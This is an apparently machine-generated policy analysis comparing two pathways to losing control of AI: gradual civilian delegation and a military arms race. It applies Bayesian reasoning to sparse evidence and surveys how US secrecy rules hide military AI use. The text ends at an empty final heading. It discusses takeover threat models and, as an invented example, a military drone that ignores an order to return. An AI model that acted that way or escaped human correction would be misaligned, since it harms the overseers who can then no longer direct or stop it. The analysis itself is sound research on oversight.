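# Why military AI deployment is hard to observe, and how that biases comparisons of AI loss-of-control pathways

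## Two ways control over AI could be lost, and how they have been compared

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter. Alan Turing raised the possibility in 1951. California's Senate Bill 53 now lists loss of control among the incidents that developers of advanced AI must report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes it as a systemic risk (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025).

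People often compare two pathways by which humans could lose control of AI. In the civilian-delegation pathway, firms, public services and individuals hand more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. In the arms-race pathway, states deploy military AI faster than they can make it safe, because they fear falling behind rivals.

Which pathway looks more pressing depends partly on what AI already does in civilian and military settings, and the evidence is better for civilian use. Statistical agencies and companies survey and log civilian use, while outsiders mostly infer military use from partial disclosures, leaks and promotional claims. Judging how this difference affects the comparison first requires describing both pathways in enough detail to tell what would count as evidence for each.

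### What counts as losing control

Loss of control over AI has no agreed definition. Stix and colleagues reviewed definitions in laws and research papers and found that they conflict. Some writers reserve the term for systems more intelligent than humans, while others require only that a system be sufficiently capable. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by a large group of experts, uses the term only when there is no clear path to regaining control, but the European code does not require this.

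Stix and colleagues propose a scale instead. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction. The definition used here does not require permanence, so it includes bounded loss of control. It also includes the slow disempowerment of people, which is half the subject here. Stix and colleagues left that out of their scale because of its uncertain nature.

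Control could also be lost in ways other than these two pathways. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, adds that a person could deliberately release a dangerous system, or automated AI research could outpace its safeguards. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) counts the July 2026 security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a recent loss-of-control incident. The breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating a model, so it fits neither pathway well.

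### Civilian delegation

The fullest causal account is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They start from the claim that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because they need human work and thought. People also influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but much of their influence comes from this need and goes unnoticed. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, so if businesses as a whole ignored people, they would run short of both customers and staff.

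The chain begins when a firm lets an AI system choose suppliers, screen job applicants or place investments. If the system decides faster and better than staff do, a rival that keeps a person checking every decision is slower and has higher costs, so it loses business to firms that skip the check. Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures to replace people with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Wage rules, safety standards and payroll taxes burden human labour but mostly don't apply to software. People also stop training for a task once they expect machines to take it over, which makes the takeover harder to avoid.

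Public bodies also have reasons to adopt AI, including cost and speed. AI systems help to draft legislation, apply rules to cases and advise politicians on what the law is. Oversight weakens because the work is too fast and too extensive for people to follow closely.

The account differs from ordinary worries about automation in claiming that the feedback then weakens. When wages make up a smaller share of income, households matter less as customers. When tax revenue comes from AI profits instead of wages, a government has less need to keep its citizens educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and are less accountable to their populations. AI systems also replace police and soldiers, and are less likely than they are to refuse an order. None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone, because each may do exactly what its operator asked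 while the combined effect of those requests moves away from what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when healthy institutions try to correct failing ones, they can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people have money again. But that money now comes from the state, and they have lost the leverage that taxpayers held over it.

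Kulveit and colleagues give no date for when reversal becomes impractical, and they list locating such thresholds as an open research question. Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why it would become impractical: people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the systems off would halt infrastructure on which livelihoods depend. On that reasoning, different sectors would reach the point at different times, and it could pass unnoticed.

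Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret a new technology, organise for and against it, and sometimes fight over it, so he thinks it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues consider why people might fail to notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one institution spills over into others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, also lobby governments and shape opinion. This makes successful resistance look difficult but does not establish that it would fail, and Kulveit and colleagues hold that intervention is still possible. Jedlička argues from social theory and historical analogy and does not quantify how far opposition would lower the risk. The dispute is mostly about how likely the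 process is to end in catastrophe, and much less about whether its early steps are real.

### The arms race

No single account of the arms-race pathway is as complete, so its steps have to be pieced together from several sources. Hendrycks and colleagues explain the competitive pressure. States have no higher authority to guarantee their safety, so each watches its strength relative to the others, and a government that expects a rival to pull ahead may accept risks it would otherwise refuse. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. For contrast, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

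That passage is about states that use AI to improve AI without human researchers. Whether it also applies to targeting or command software is debatable, because a leader who would gamble on a superintelligence to win a war might still refuse a targeting system that hits the wrong targets.

Kempkey and colleagues describe how the handover could happen in any war other than a direct conflict between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. They propose roughly three steps. First, war makes time and resources scarce. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its operators intend, is slow and often costly, so commanders may accept systems that have had less alignment work and build them into command, logistics and intelligence. Next, commanders give those systems access to sensitive data, the power to issue commands and freedom to act without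 approval. Finally, errors become hard to catch because monitors lack reliable information from inside the conflict zone and may be unable to tell whether an AI system caused what they see. Even if they can tell, nobody may have the jurisdiction or physical access to shut the system down.

Reversal becomes impractical here because, in the view of Hendrycks and colleagues, a modern force without AI would be outmatched, which leaves a government little choice but to keep relying on automated defence. This happens once both sides depend on such systems, possibly long before people have forgotten how to do the work by hand. Both sides would have to agree to reduce their reliance together, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep a treaty on AI development that nobody can verify.

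Kempkey and colleagues name most of the weak points in this argument. Armies may prefer predictable weapons because failure in war has such serious consequences. Making a system safe may turn out to reduce its speed or capability only slightly. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether conflict adds any pressure to hurry beyond what ordinary competition over AI will produce. If it adds none, there is much less reason to treat this as a separate pathway.

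### Where the pathways overlap

Hendrycks and colleagues combine the two pathways. They warn that militaries and companies alike could grow so dependent on automation that people lose meaningful control. Their account begins with AI systems that write office emails, moves on to systems that supervise departments and run supply chains, and ends with the armed forces. At every stage, people give up control through a series of small, sensible decisions, each justified by the time or money it saves.

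The overlap also goes the other way. Kulveit and colleagues list geopolitical competition first among the reasons states would adopt AI, and they include military applications. Their argument also covers automated security forces, since a government that no longer needs soldiers can act without their consent.

Whether an organisation is military is therefore a poor guide to which pathway it is following. A defence ministry that lets software approve orders for spare parts to save money is behaving like any other public service. A power company that automates its control room because the government fears a rival's lead is responding to race pressure. The pathways differ in the motive for the handover and in whether someone cut safety work short to move faster than an adversary. Because public records seldom give motives, this report later compares how likely an observation is under each pathway.

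### Five levels of adoption

Both chains depend on delegation, which means giving an AI system a decision or task without a person checking the result before it takes effect. Most of the available evidence concerns uses of AI that fall short of this. An imaginary insurer and an imaginary air force illustrate five levels that need to be distinguished.

| Level | What it means | Insurer | Air force |
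|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The rules allow staff to use an AI system | The compliance office approves a chatbot | The ministry clears a model for its secret network |
| Access | Staff can actually reach it | Every employee has an account | Analysts find it on their terminals |
| Use | People do real work with it | Some claims handlers summarise files with it | Some analysts summarise reports with it |
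| Integration into a workflow | A standing procedure relies on its output | Every claim arrives with an AI recommendation | Every planning meeting starts from an AI-ranked list |
| Delegation | Its output takes effect without a human check | The system pays or refuses small claims alone | The system redirects surveillance drones alone |

AI is deployed when people use it for real work or operations. They can have permission and access for years without using it. The step that matters most for loss of control, from integration to delegation, may leave no trace. For example, a claims handler who used to read each recommendation may start clicking "approve" without reading it, though officially a person still checks each one. People in the planning meeting can likewise stop checking the ranked list.

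Stix and colleagues sort the conditions of a deployment into related categories: the system's setting and purpose, its means of affecting the world, and the authorisations it holds. They call these authorisations "permissions", and they mean those of the AI system, whereas permission in the table belongs to the staff. They advise operators to treat military settings, critical infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes.

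### Attempts at comparison

In 2021, researchers sent a questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, had occurred because of AI, and then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The answers therefore show only which kind of catastrophe respondents expected if one occurred, not how likely a catastrophe is.

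Median probabilities for the five scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" received 20%. Individual respondents, however, disagreed sharply. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The categories are the larger problem for this question. One scenario, from a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, resembles civilian delegation. He imagined machine learning pushing society towards whatever it can measure, leading to what he called a "slow-rolling catastrophe". No scenario matched the arms-race pathway. The "war" scenario meant a catastrophe that people cause deliberately in a war that AI has made worse, but leaders who choose to fire their weapons have not lost control of them. The organisers also conceded that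 the scenarios could overlap, and their definition of catastrophe included cases where humanity suffers from using too little AI.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, and they published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

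Competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks (rated as a single risk), and AI systems' dangerous capabilities tied for the highest severity score, at 3.49 out of 5. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, experts put the chance of catastrophe at 16.6% for competitive dynamics (95% interval 12.0 to 21.6) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5). With pragmatic countermeasures, their estimates fell to about 7% and 12%. Loss of human agency, another of the 24 risks, did not reach the top five. Overreliance on AI, a closely related risk, ranked 20th by severity.

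The items do not support the conclusion that racing is the greater danger. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race among AI developers or states, so a price war between two software companies counts as much as a military contest. Their weapons item covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, which repeats the difficulty with "war" in 2021. Civilian delegation may also be counted under power centralization, which scored 3.47. To explain why that risk persists even with countermeasures, Saeri and colleagues cite the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that power stays dispersed only while institutions need people.

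The survey's design probably lowers the ratings of slow risks as well. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophe in security than in a gradual social shift. The survey's five-year window also closes in September 2030. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, thinks humanity may well cede control gradually, and he places most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. Someone who shared his view could rate the danger low in this survey without contradicting it. Experts also rated severity only in fields where they claimed knowledge, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so rather different panels may have rated any two risks in the ranking.

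Kempkey and colleagues come closest to assessing the arms-race mechanism, but decline to quantify it. They break the risks of escalation to great-power war and of terrorism into factors and judge each one, but for loss of control they judge only whether each link is plausible, whether conflict adds anything new, and how bad the result would be. They call the loss-of-control hypothesis the most speculative of their three, with little direct evidence, and recommend it for further work. Their comparison does not include civilian delegation.

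None of these exercises compares the two pathways as defined here, and all of them collect judgements. Saeri and colleagues state that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Those beliefs rely on impressions of where AI is already used. The panel named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable of 14 sectors, and one member explained the choice by saying that AI is "deeply embedded in critical decision-making" there. Outsiders can check such a statement about finance against surveys and company filings, but experts without a security clearance can judge national security only from public information, and any error in that information affects their ratings.

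## When an observation favours one pathway over the other

Anyone who judges military AI from public information has to decide how far each new item should change their view. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, answers this for two competing hypotheses. Someone who thinks the first hypothesis three times as likely as the second holds odds of 3 to 1, and an observation changes those odds by multiplication:

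odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose a navy lets software launch its patrol drones, and people no longer approve the flights. An analyst wants to know whether the navy was racing a rival it feared would get ahead or saving money on staff. She starts with odds of 1 to 3 for racing against saving money. Then she learns that the navy halved its safety trials. If she would expect that from 60% of navies that are racing and 15% of navies that are saving money, it is four times as likely under racing. Her odds become 4 to 3, or a probability of about 57% that the navy was racing.

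Suppose she learns instead that one of the drones ignored an order to return and flew over a city. If she thinks this is equally probable under both explanations, the ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 1 to 3. The incident may well raise her estimate of how dangerous the drones are, but it isn't evidence for either explanation of why the navy deployed them.

### Diagnostic evidence

Intelligence analysts call evidence diagnostic when it affects the relative likelihood of the hypotheses under consideration. Heuer (1999) illustrates the term with a fever in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he first wrote for CIA analysts. A fever is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness the patient has, because so many illnesses cause one.

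Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* says analysts go wrong by picking the explanation they find most likely, looking for support, and failing to notice that most of the evidence they find also fits the other explanations. He recommends a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works across each row, asking how well that piece of evidence fits every hypothesis.

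He applies this to whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993, using made-up evidence. Saddam Hussein's public statement has no diagnostic value, since he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten and do nothing. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do have diagnostic value, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

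Heuer also advises analysts to try to disprove hypotheses, and to give more weight to evidence against a hypothesis than to evidence that fits it. It is easy to compile a long list of facts that fit almost any reasonable hypothesis. For example, an analyst could fill pages with military AI contracts that a ministry trying to save money would also have signed.

### Van Evera's four tests

In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera classifies evidence by the prediction it tests. He calls a prediction certain if the hypothesis cannot be true unless the prediction is, and unique if no other known hypothesis makes it. Both properties are matters of degree, and combining them gives four tests. The navy's drones can illustrate all four, with racing as the hypothesis.

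A straw in the wind is evidence that is neither certain nor unique. For example, the navy minister gives a speech about winning the AI race. Ministers in a race often give such speeches, but so do ministers who want a larger budget, so the speech changes the odds only slightly.

In a hoop test, the evidence is certain (it must exist if the explanation is true) but not unique (it could also exist if the explanation is false). For example, a navy that dropped human approval out of fear of a rival must have believed that the rival had something comparable, or soon would. The racing explanation fails if the navy did not believe this. Evidence that it did gives the explanation only weak support, because many navies that only want to save money believe the same about their rivals.

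A smoking gun is evidence that is unique to one explanation but not certain to appear even if that explanation is true. An example would be a leaked, genuine order to shorten safety trials so that a navy's drones enter service before its rival's. Hardly anything except racing would produce that order. But most navies in a race would keep such an order secret, so an analyst who has not seen one has learned almost nothing.

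A doubly decisive test is both certain and unique. If the analyst could read the full minutes of the meeting at which the admirals dropped human approval, she would probably settle the question either way. Van Evera notes that such tests are rare and most evidence is straws in the wind.

Invented probabilities show how the four differ as likelihood ratios:

| Test | Observation | Probability if racing | Probability if saving money | Ratio if she finds it | Ratio if she finds it is absent |
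|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Speech about winning the race | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | Navy believed the rival was close | 0.99 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| Smoking gun | Leaked order to cut trials and be first | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Doubly decisive | Minutes give the rival as the reason | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 0.05 |

How an analyst classifies a piece of evidence among these tests depends on what they already assume. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, uses the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which one murder suspect is a timid man, as an example. A reader who thinks a timid man could never commit a savage murder will treat his timidity as a failed hoop test and rule him out, while one who thinks it merely unlikely will treat it as only a straw in the wind.

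Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider the four categories unnecessary. Process tracing explains a single case by weighing rival accounts against detailed evidence about it. Fairfield and Charman think researchers should estimate the likelihoods directly, because evidence supports a hypothesis by degrees. They also warn that numbers for this kind of evidence are partly arbitrary. They suggest, among other things, publishing the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own starting odds, so that readers can see where they disagree. The categories are still a useful reminder that finding a piece of evidence and failing to find it can carry very different weight.

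### What a public record is worth

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows whether each event happened, but outsiders usually know only whether someone reported it. Let d be the chance that a real deployment leaves a public record, and f the chance that a record appears when there is no deployment, for example because a contractor described a trial as a working system. The average of d across all real deployments in a sector is that sector's recorded share.

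The two hypotheses are now that a particular deployment exists and that it does not. A record has a likelihood ratio of d/f, and the absence of a record has a ratio of (1−d)/(1−f). Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a given bank uses AI to decide on loans, and a 50% chance that a given army uses AI to choose targets. The values of d and f below are invented.

| | Bank (d = 0.9, f = 0.05) | Army (d = 0.2, f = 0.1) |
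|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a record | 18 | 2 |
| Probability of deployment after a record | 95% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | about 0.11 | about 0.89 |
| Probability of deployment after silence | about 10% | 47% |

She learns much less about the army in either case. Four independent reports about the army would give a combined ratio of 16, which is still lower than the ratio from a single report about the bank. She would need about 19 independent silences about the army to learn as much as she does from one silence about the bank. Real reports are often not independent, since several may repeat the same press release.

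Secrecy lowers d, which mainly makes silence uninformative, while exaggeration raises f, which mainly weakens reports as evidence. If f for the army fell from 0.1 to 0.01 while d stayed at 0.2, a report would have a ratio of 20, slightly better than the bank's, but the ratio for silence would only move from 0.89 to 0.81. A report about a very secretive army can therefore be strong evidence if false reports are rare enough.

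Historians have long argued, in effect, over these two numbers, and Van Evera describes a case of each. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II talked of war at a meeting with his military leaders, and one school of historians takes this as a sign that the German elite was plotting to start a major war. Critics reply that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he didn't mean, which implies that f is high. Some historians attribute the Spanish-American War of 1898 to a conspiracy of American leaders who wanted the Philippines. The leaders' diaries, private letters and official archives don't mention a conspiracy, but believers answer that good conspirators leave no records, which implies that d is low.

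People can do the same with military AI, dismissing a general's boast about autonomous weapons as bluster or explaining an army's silence as secrecy. The secrecy explanation is hard to refute, because someone who sets d close to zero can keep believing in a secret deployment however long the silence lasts. An estimate of d therefore needs independent support. Heuer lists four reasons why an analyst may not see expected evidence: the thing did not happen, outsiders cannot normally observe it, someone is concealing it, or nobody has looked. The last is often the easiest to check. When d is close to one, silence can be nearly conclusive. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, in which a person who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that the pocket holds none. Similarly, an inspector who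 searched complete flight logs and found no drone flights without human approval would have strong evidence that there were none.

Poor visibility also weakens the tests of motive. In the hoop test, the analyst may be unable to read what the navy believed about its rival and have to rely on public reports, with the army's d of 0.2 and f of 0.1. If the navy was racing, the chance that she finds a report of that belief is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 19.9%. If it was saving money, the chance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 17%. When she finds no report, the ratio is 0.801/0.83, about 0.97. Direct knowledge that the navy held no such belief had a ratio of 0.03 and would have nearly eliminated the racing explanation. Mahoney, another political scientist, argues that where there is considerable doubt, hoop tests and smoking guns become straws in the wind.

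If d and f are the same under both explanations, a report's ratio cannot exceed d/f, which is 2 here, however decisive the reported fact would be. Only a better source raises that limit. For example, a document that outsiders can authenticate has a much lower f than an anonymous claim about what the document contains.

In practice, d and f may differ between the explanations. A state racing a rival might hide a new system to surprise the rival, or advertise one that barely works to deter the rival. Heuer suggests noting beside each piece of evidence how easily someone could conceal or fake it and whether they would have a reason to.

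### Pathways that can both be true

One objection to comparing the pathways by their odds is that civilian delegation and an arms race can happen together. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science. She reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda Crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France in Sudan, and found that the same evidence can lead to new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once researchers allow for other relationships between the explanations.

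Odds between the two pathways could mislead because they don't show how likely either pathway is. Probabilities of 2% and 1% give the same odds as 40% and 20%. Odds could also mislead if the analyst treats the pathways as exclusive, because raising the probability of one then means lowering the probability of the other. A leaked order to rush the navy's drones would make civilian delegation look less likely, even though nothing had changed in any bank or hospital.

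Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) defend the method against such doubts in *Understanding Bayesianism*. They explain that Bayes' rule holds whether or not the hypotheses exclude each other, because it only rearranges the ordinary rule for the probability that two things are both true. On this view, the difficulty comes from how the analyst words the hypotheses.

Fairfield and Charman show how to reword overlapping hypotheses so that only one can be true. Their example is presidents who won office on protectionist promises and then broke them, either because they thought this best for voters or because they hoped to profit from it. If both motives may have contributed, the researcher can compare five hypotheses: predominantly the first motive, mostly the first, an even mixture, mostly the second, and predominantly the second. Fairfield and Charman admit that someone still has to define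 where "mostly" ends and "predominantly" begins.

Such a scale works for a single decision like the navy's, where fear of a rival and the wish to save money may both have contributed. It works badly for the pathways as a whole, because "an even mixture" could describe a world where both are negligible or one where both are far advanced, and anyone worried about losing control of AI needs to know which.

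The objection therefore holds against using a single set of odds to compare the pathways, so the analyst should estimate the strength of each one separately. For each observation, she compares how probable it would be if the arms race were strong with how probable it would be if the arms race were weak, then does the same for civilian delegation. This gives her two likelihood ratios. With invented numbers again, the leaked order might have a ratio of 10 for the arms race and 1 for civilian delegation, while a survey showing that insurers no longer review automated refusals might have a ratio of 1 for the arms race and 5 for civilian delegation. Some observations could raise both estimates. The odds of racing versus saving money as the motive then have a narrower use in explaining why one institution handed over one decision.

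## What classification removes from the public record

The imaginary army in the last section had a 20% chance of leaving a public trace of its AI. Nobody has measured this chance for a real army, but the US rules that affect it are mostly public. If the US Army started using software that analyzes drone video and ranks possible targets, several rules could bring it to public notice, but nearly all of them have an exemption that would apply.

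### The federal inventory

Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. Donald Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, and two years later Congress made them compulsory in the Advancing American AI Act. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* acknowledges that the act exempts the department, so the inventories don't cover the Army's AI software.

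Another agency using the same software would probably leave it out of its inventory too. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects the inventories, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excludes the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, meaning a government computer system for intelligence, military command or weapons.

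The Defense Department's reporting exemption goes well beyond secret work. It covers programs that schedule appointments at a military hospital or order spare parts, though a civilian agency would have to report the same programs. The exemption therefore hides some evidence of ordinary, cost-saving delegation as well as evidence of an arms race.

OMB still requires the Defense Department, but not the intelligence agencies, to publish a summary of its reasons when it waives a required precaution for AI. Agencies must take these precautions, such as testing, before they use AI for decisions with serious effects on people. In its late 2024 statement on an earlier version of the rule, the Defense Department reported that it had no waivers and did not plan to issue any for the time being. It also said that it keeps an internal inventory, so some of the missing information exists but is not public.

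### What the civilian inventory contains

The civilian inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, at 447. Entries can give a system's purpose, stage of development, supplier and the date it went into operation. The inventory shows, for example, that 102 of the uses rely on a version of Microsoft's Copilot.

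News outlets reported different growth rates for the inventory because they used different 2024 totals. Government Executive reported a rise of 105% in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70%. The consolidated list that OMB first published in December 2024 held 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, FedScoop reported at the time. The final 2024 inventory held 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, according to FedScoop's later article *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The 2025 total of 3,611 is 105.5% higher than the first count and 69.3% higher than the second. The lower figure is fairer because it compares two finished inventories.

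Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman told FedScoop came from a change in reporting, not a major change in what NASA does with AI. Without NASA, the rise is about 51%.

The inventory also isn't a count of deployments. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, a 2026 analysis by the think tank Brookings, reports that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were pilots or had not yet reached that stage. About 9% of all entries are retired uses. OMB counts a use as operational if an agency is actively authorising or using it, so permission alone may be enough. But agencies can report each of 20 common uses, including drafting documents and generating code, just once, which hides how widespread they are.

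Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found duplicate entries and empty fields in the 2023 and 2024 inventories (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed uses with serious effects on people lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders could find these defects because the entries are public. A reporter who sees NASA's total jump can ask NASA why, but nobody outside the government can do the same with the Defense Department's internal list.

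### Rules for secret systems

AI inside national security systems has its own rules. Under the Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), agencies had to assess and catalogue "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist. If an agency added its own categories of banned or high-impact AI, it had to publish a list of them. But the list would cover kinds of use, not individual systems, and the agency could put some of the categories in a classified annex, a secret appendix to a public document. Outsiders may know that an annex exists without knowing how much it contains.

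The framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to a separate Defense Department policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive is public, but it does not list which weapons have passed. The defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year requires the department to report to congressional committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Members who read classified parts of those reports cannot repeat what they learn.

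In June 2026 Trump rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for a new policy with reporting requirements, a revised Directive 3000.09 and a classified annex, all within 90 days, or by early September. The new policy is supposed to resemble the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", but the memorandum does not specify whether any of the reports will be public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum contains nothing like the old framework's bans and minimum safeguards. Restoring them in the new policy would not necessarily let outsiders see which systems it covers.

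A document can also stay out of public view without being classified. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. The doctrine isn't secret, but the Pentagon did not publish it, and the public learned of the change because Bloomberg News obtained a copy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's report, describes a new chapter on systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. At present, according to the chapter, people initiate the actions. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always "in the loop" for critical decisions. The newest public version dates from 2018, so someone who wants to know what checks the Army's target-ranking software should go through has to rely on eight-year-old rules.

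### What GAO could count

The Defense Department has had trouble counting its own AI. In December 2020, Congress asked for an inventory of the department's AI activities, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's main AI office, delivered one in April 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the inventory contained 685 project and line-item accounts that included AI. These are budget categories, so one account might pay for several AI systems, or for a large weapon with a little AI in it.

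The inventory left out classified activities and everything the department paid for with operations and maintenance money. The second omission may matter just as much, because that money pays for running systems, while research money pays for developing them. The inventory could therefore omit unclassified software that the Army had finished and used every day.

The center attributed the omissions not to secrecy but to staff not having finished converting the budget documents for either category into machine-readable form. It could not estimate how many activities were missing. GAO also surveyed 39 defence organisations and found no consistent definition of AI or method of tracking it. Tracking was difficult partly because AI is usually a component of another system and has no budget line of its own. Heuer's advice to ask whether anyone has looked is useful here, because the department could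 not have shown Congress some of what the public cannot see.

Classification affected the audit itself. GAO sent Congress a restricted report in February 2022 and published a shorter version in March. The public version gives the inventory's total as 685 but, at the department's request, omits most of the method and the definitions that determined what counted as AI.

GAO made seven recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. By August 2026 GAO had closed six as implemented:

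| | Recommendation | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make future AI strategies comprehensive | Closed | New strategy in November 2023 |
| 2 | Set a procedure for reviewing the strategy | Closed | Guidance in 2024 provides for yearly reviews |
| 3 | Plan how to complete the AI inventory and budget data | Closed | The department produced a roadmap for OMB |
| 4 | Define outcomes and measure performance | Closed | Goals in the 2023 strategy, measures in the 2024 guidance |
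| 5 | Plan the rollout of a shared platform for developing AI | Closed | The department dropped the platform and adopted alternatives |
| 6 | Agree on common AI terms | Closed | Memo on terminology in September 2023 |
| 7 | Define who is responsible for what when organisations work together on AI | Open | The promised directive had not appeared by August 2025 |

The third recommendation matters most to outsiders. GAO closed it after receiving the plan it had asked for, so the closure doesn't mean that the department finished the inventory or that the public can see it.

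GAO's later audits of defence AI have dealt with other subjects, such as the department's AI workforce in December 2023. Its 2025 report on generative AI found that AI uses at 11 civilian agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. GAO also interviewed Defense Department officials about obstacles to using AI, but left the department out of the count because the 2022 act exempts it from the inventory.

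### Courts and the double black box

A lawsuit can force an organisation to hand over documents it would not otherwise publish. But the US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence if disclosing it would harm national security. The head of the responsible department has to claim the privilege formally, and the judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger of such harm, sometimes without reading the documents.

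The Supreme Court set out these rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians who died asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the court upheld the refusal. After the Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, a daughter of one of the dead men found that it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. An appeals court still declined in 2005 to find that the government had deceived the judges.

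The state secrets privilege can end a case. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping to arrange secret CIA prisoner flights, because it thought the company could not defend itself without risking state secrets. If the Army's software ranked a house as a target and a resident was then killed, a court could dismiss the family's suit for the same reason, even if they sued the software's maker instead of the Army.

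Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security, calls the combination of government secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. Secrecy keeps the public, and often Congress and the courts, from seeing what the security agencies do. The AI model's workings may be obscure even to the people who use it. Each problem makes the other harder to solve. An officer with a security clearance may be unable to explain why the software ranked one building above another, while the outside researchers best able to find out don't have access to it.

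Deeks is concerned with whether such systems are lawful and whether anyone can be held responsible for them, but her argument also affects how much can be learned about loss of control. An inspector with access to the classified information could confirm that the Army has the software and that officers approve its suggestions. To find out whether the officers still exercise judgement, the inspector would also need to know how often the software is wrong and how often the officers notice.

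### What still gets out

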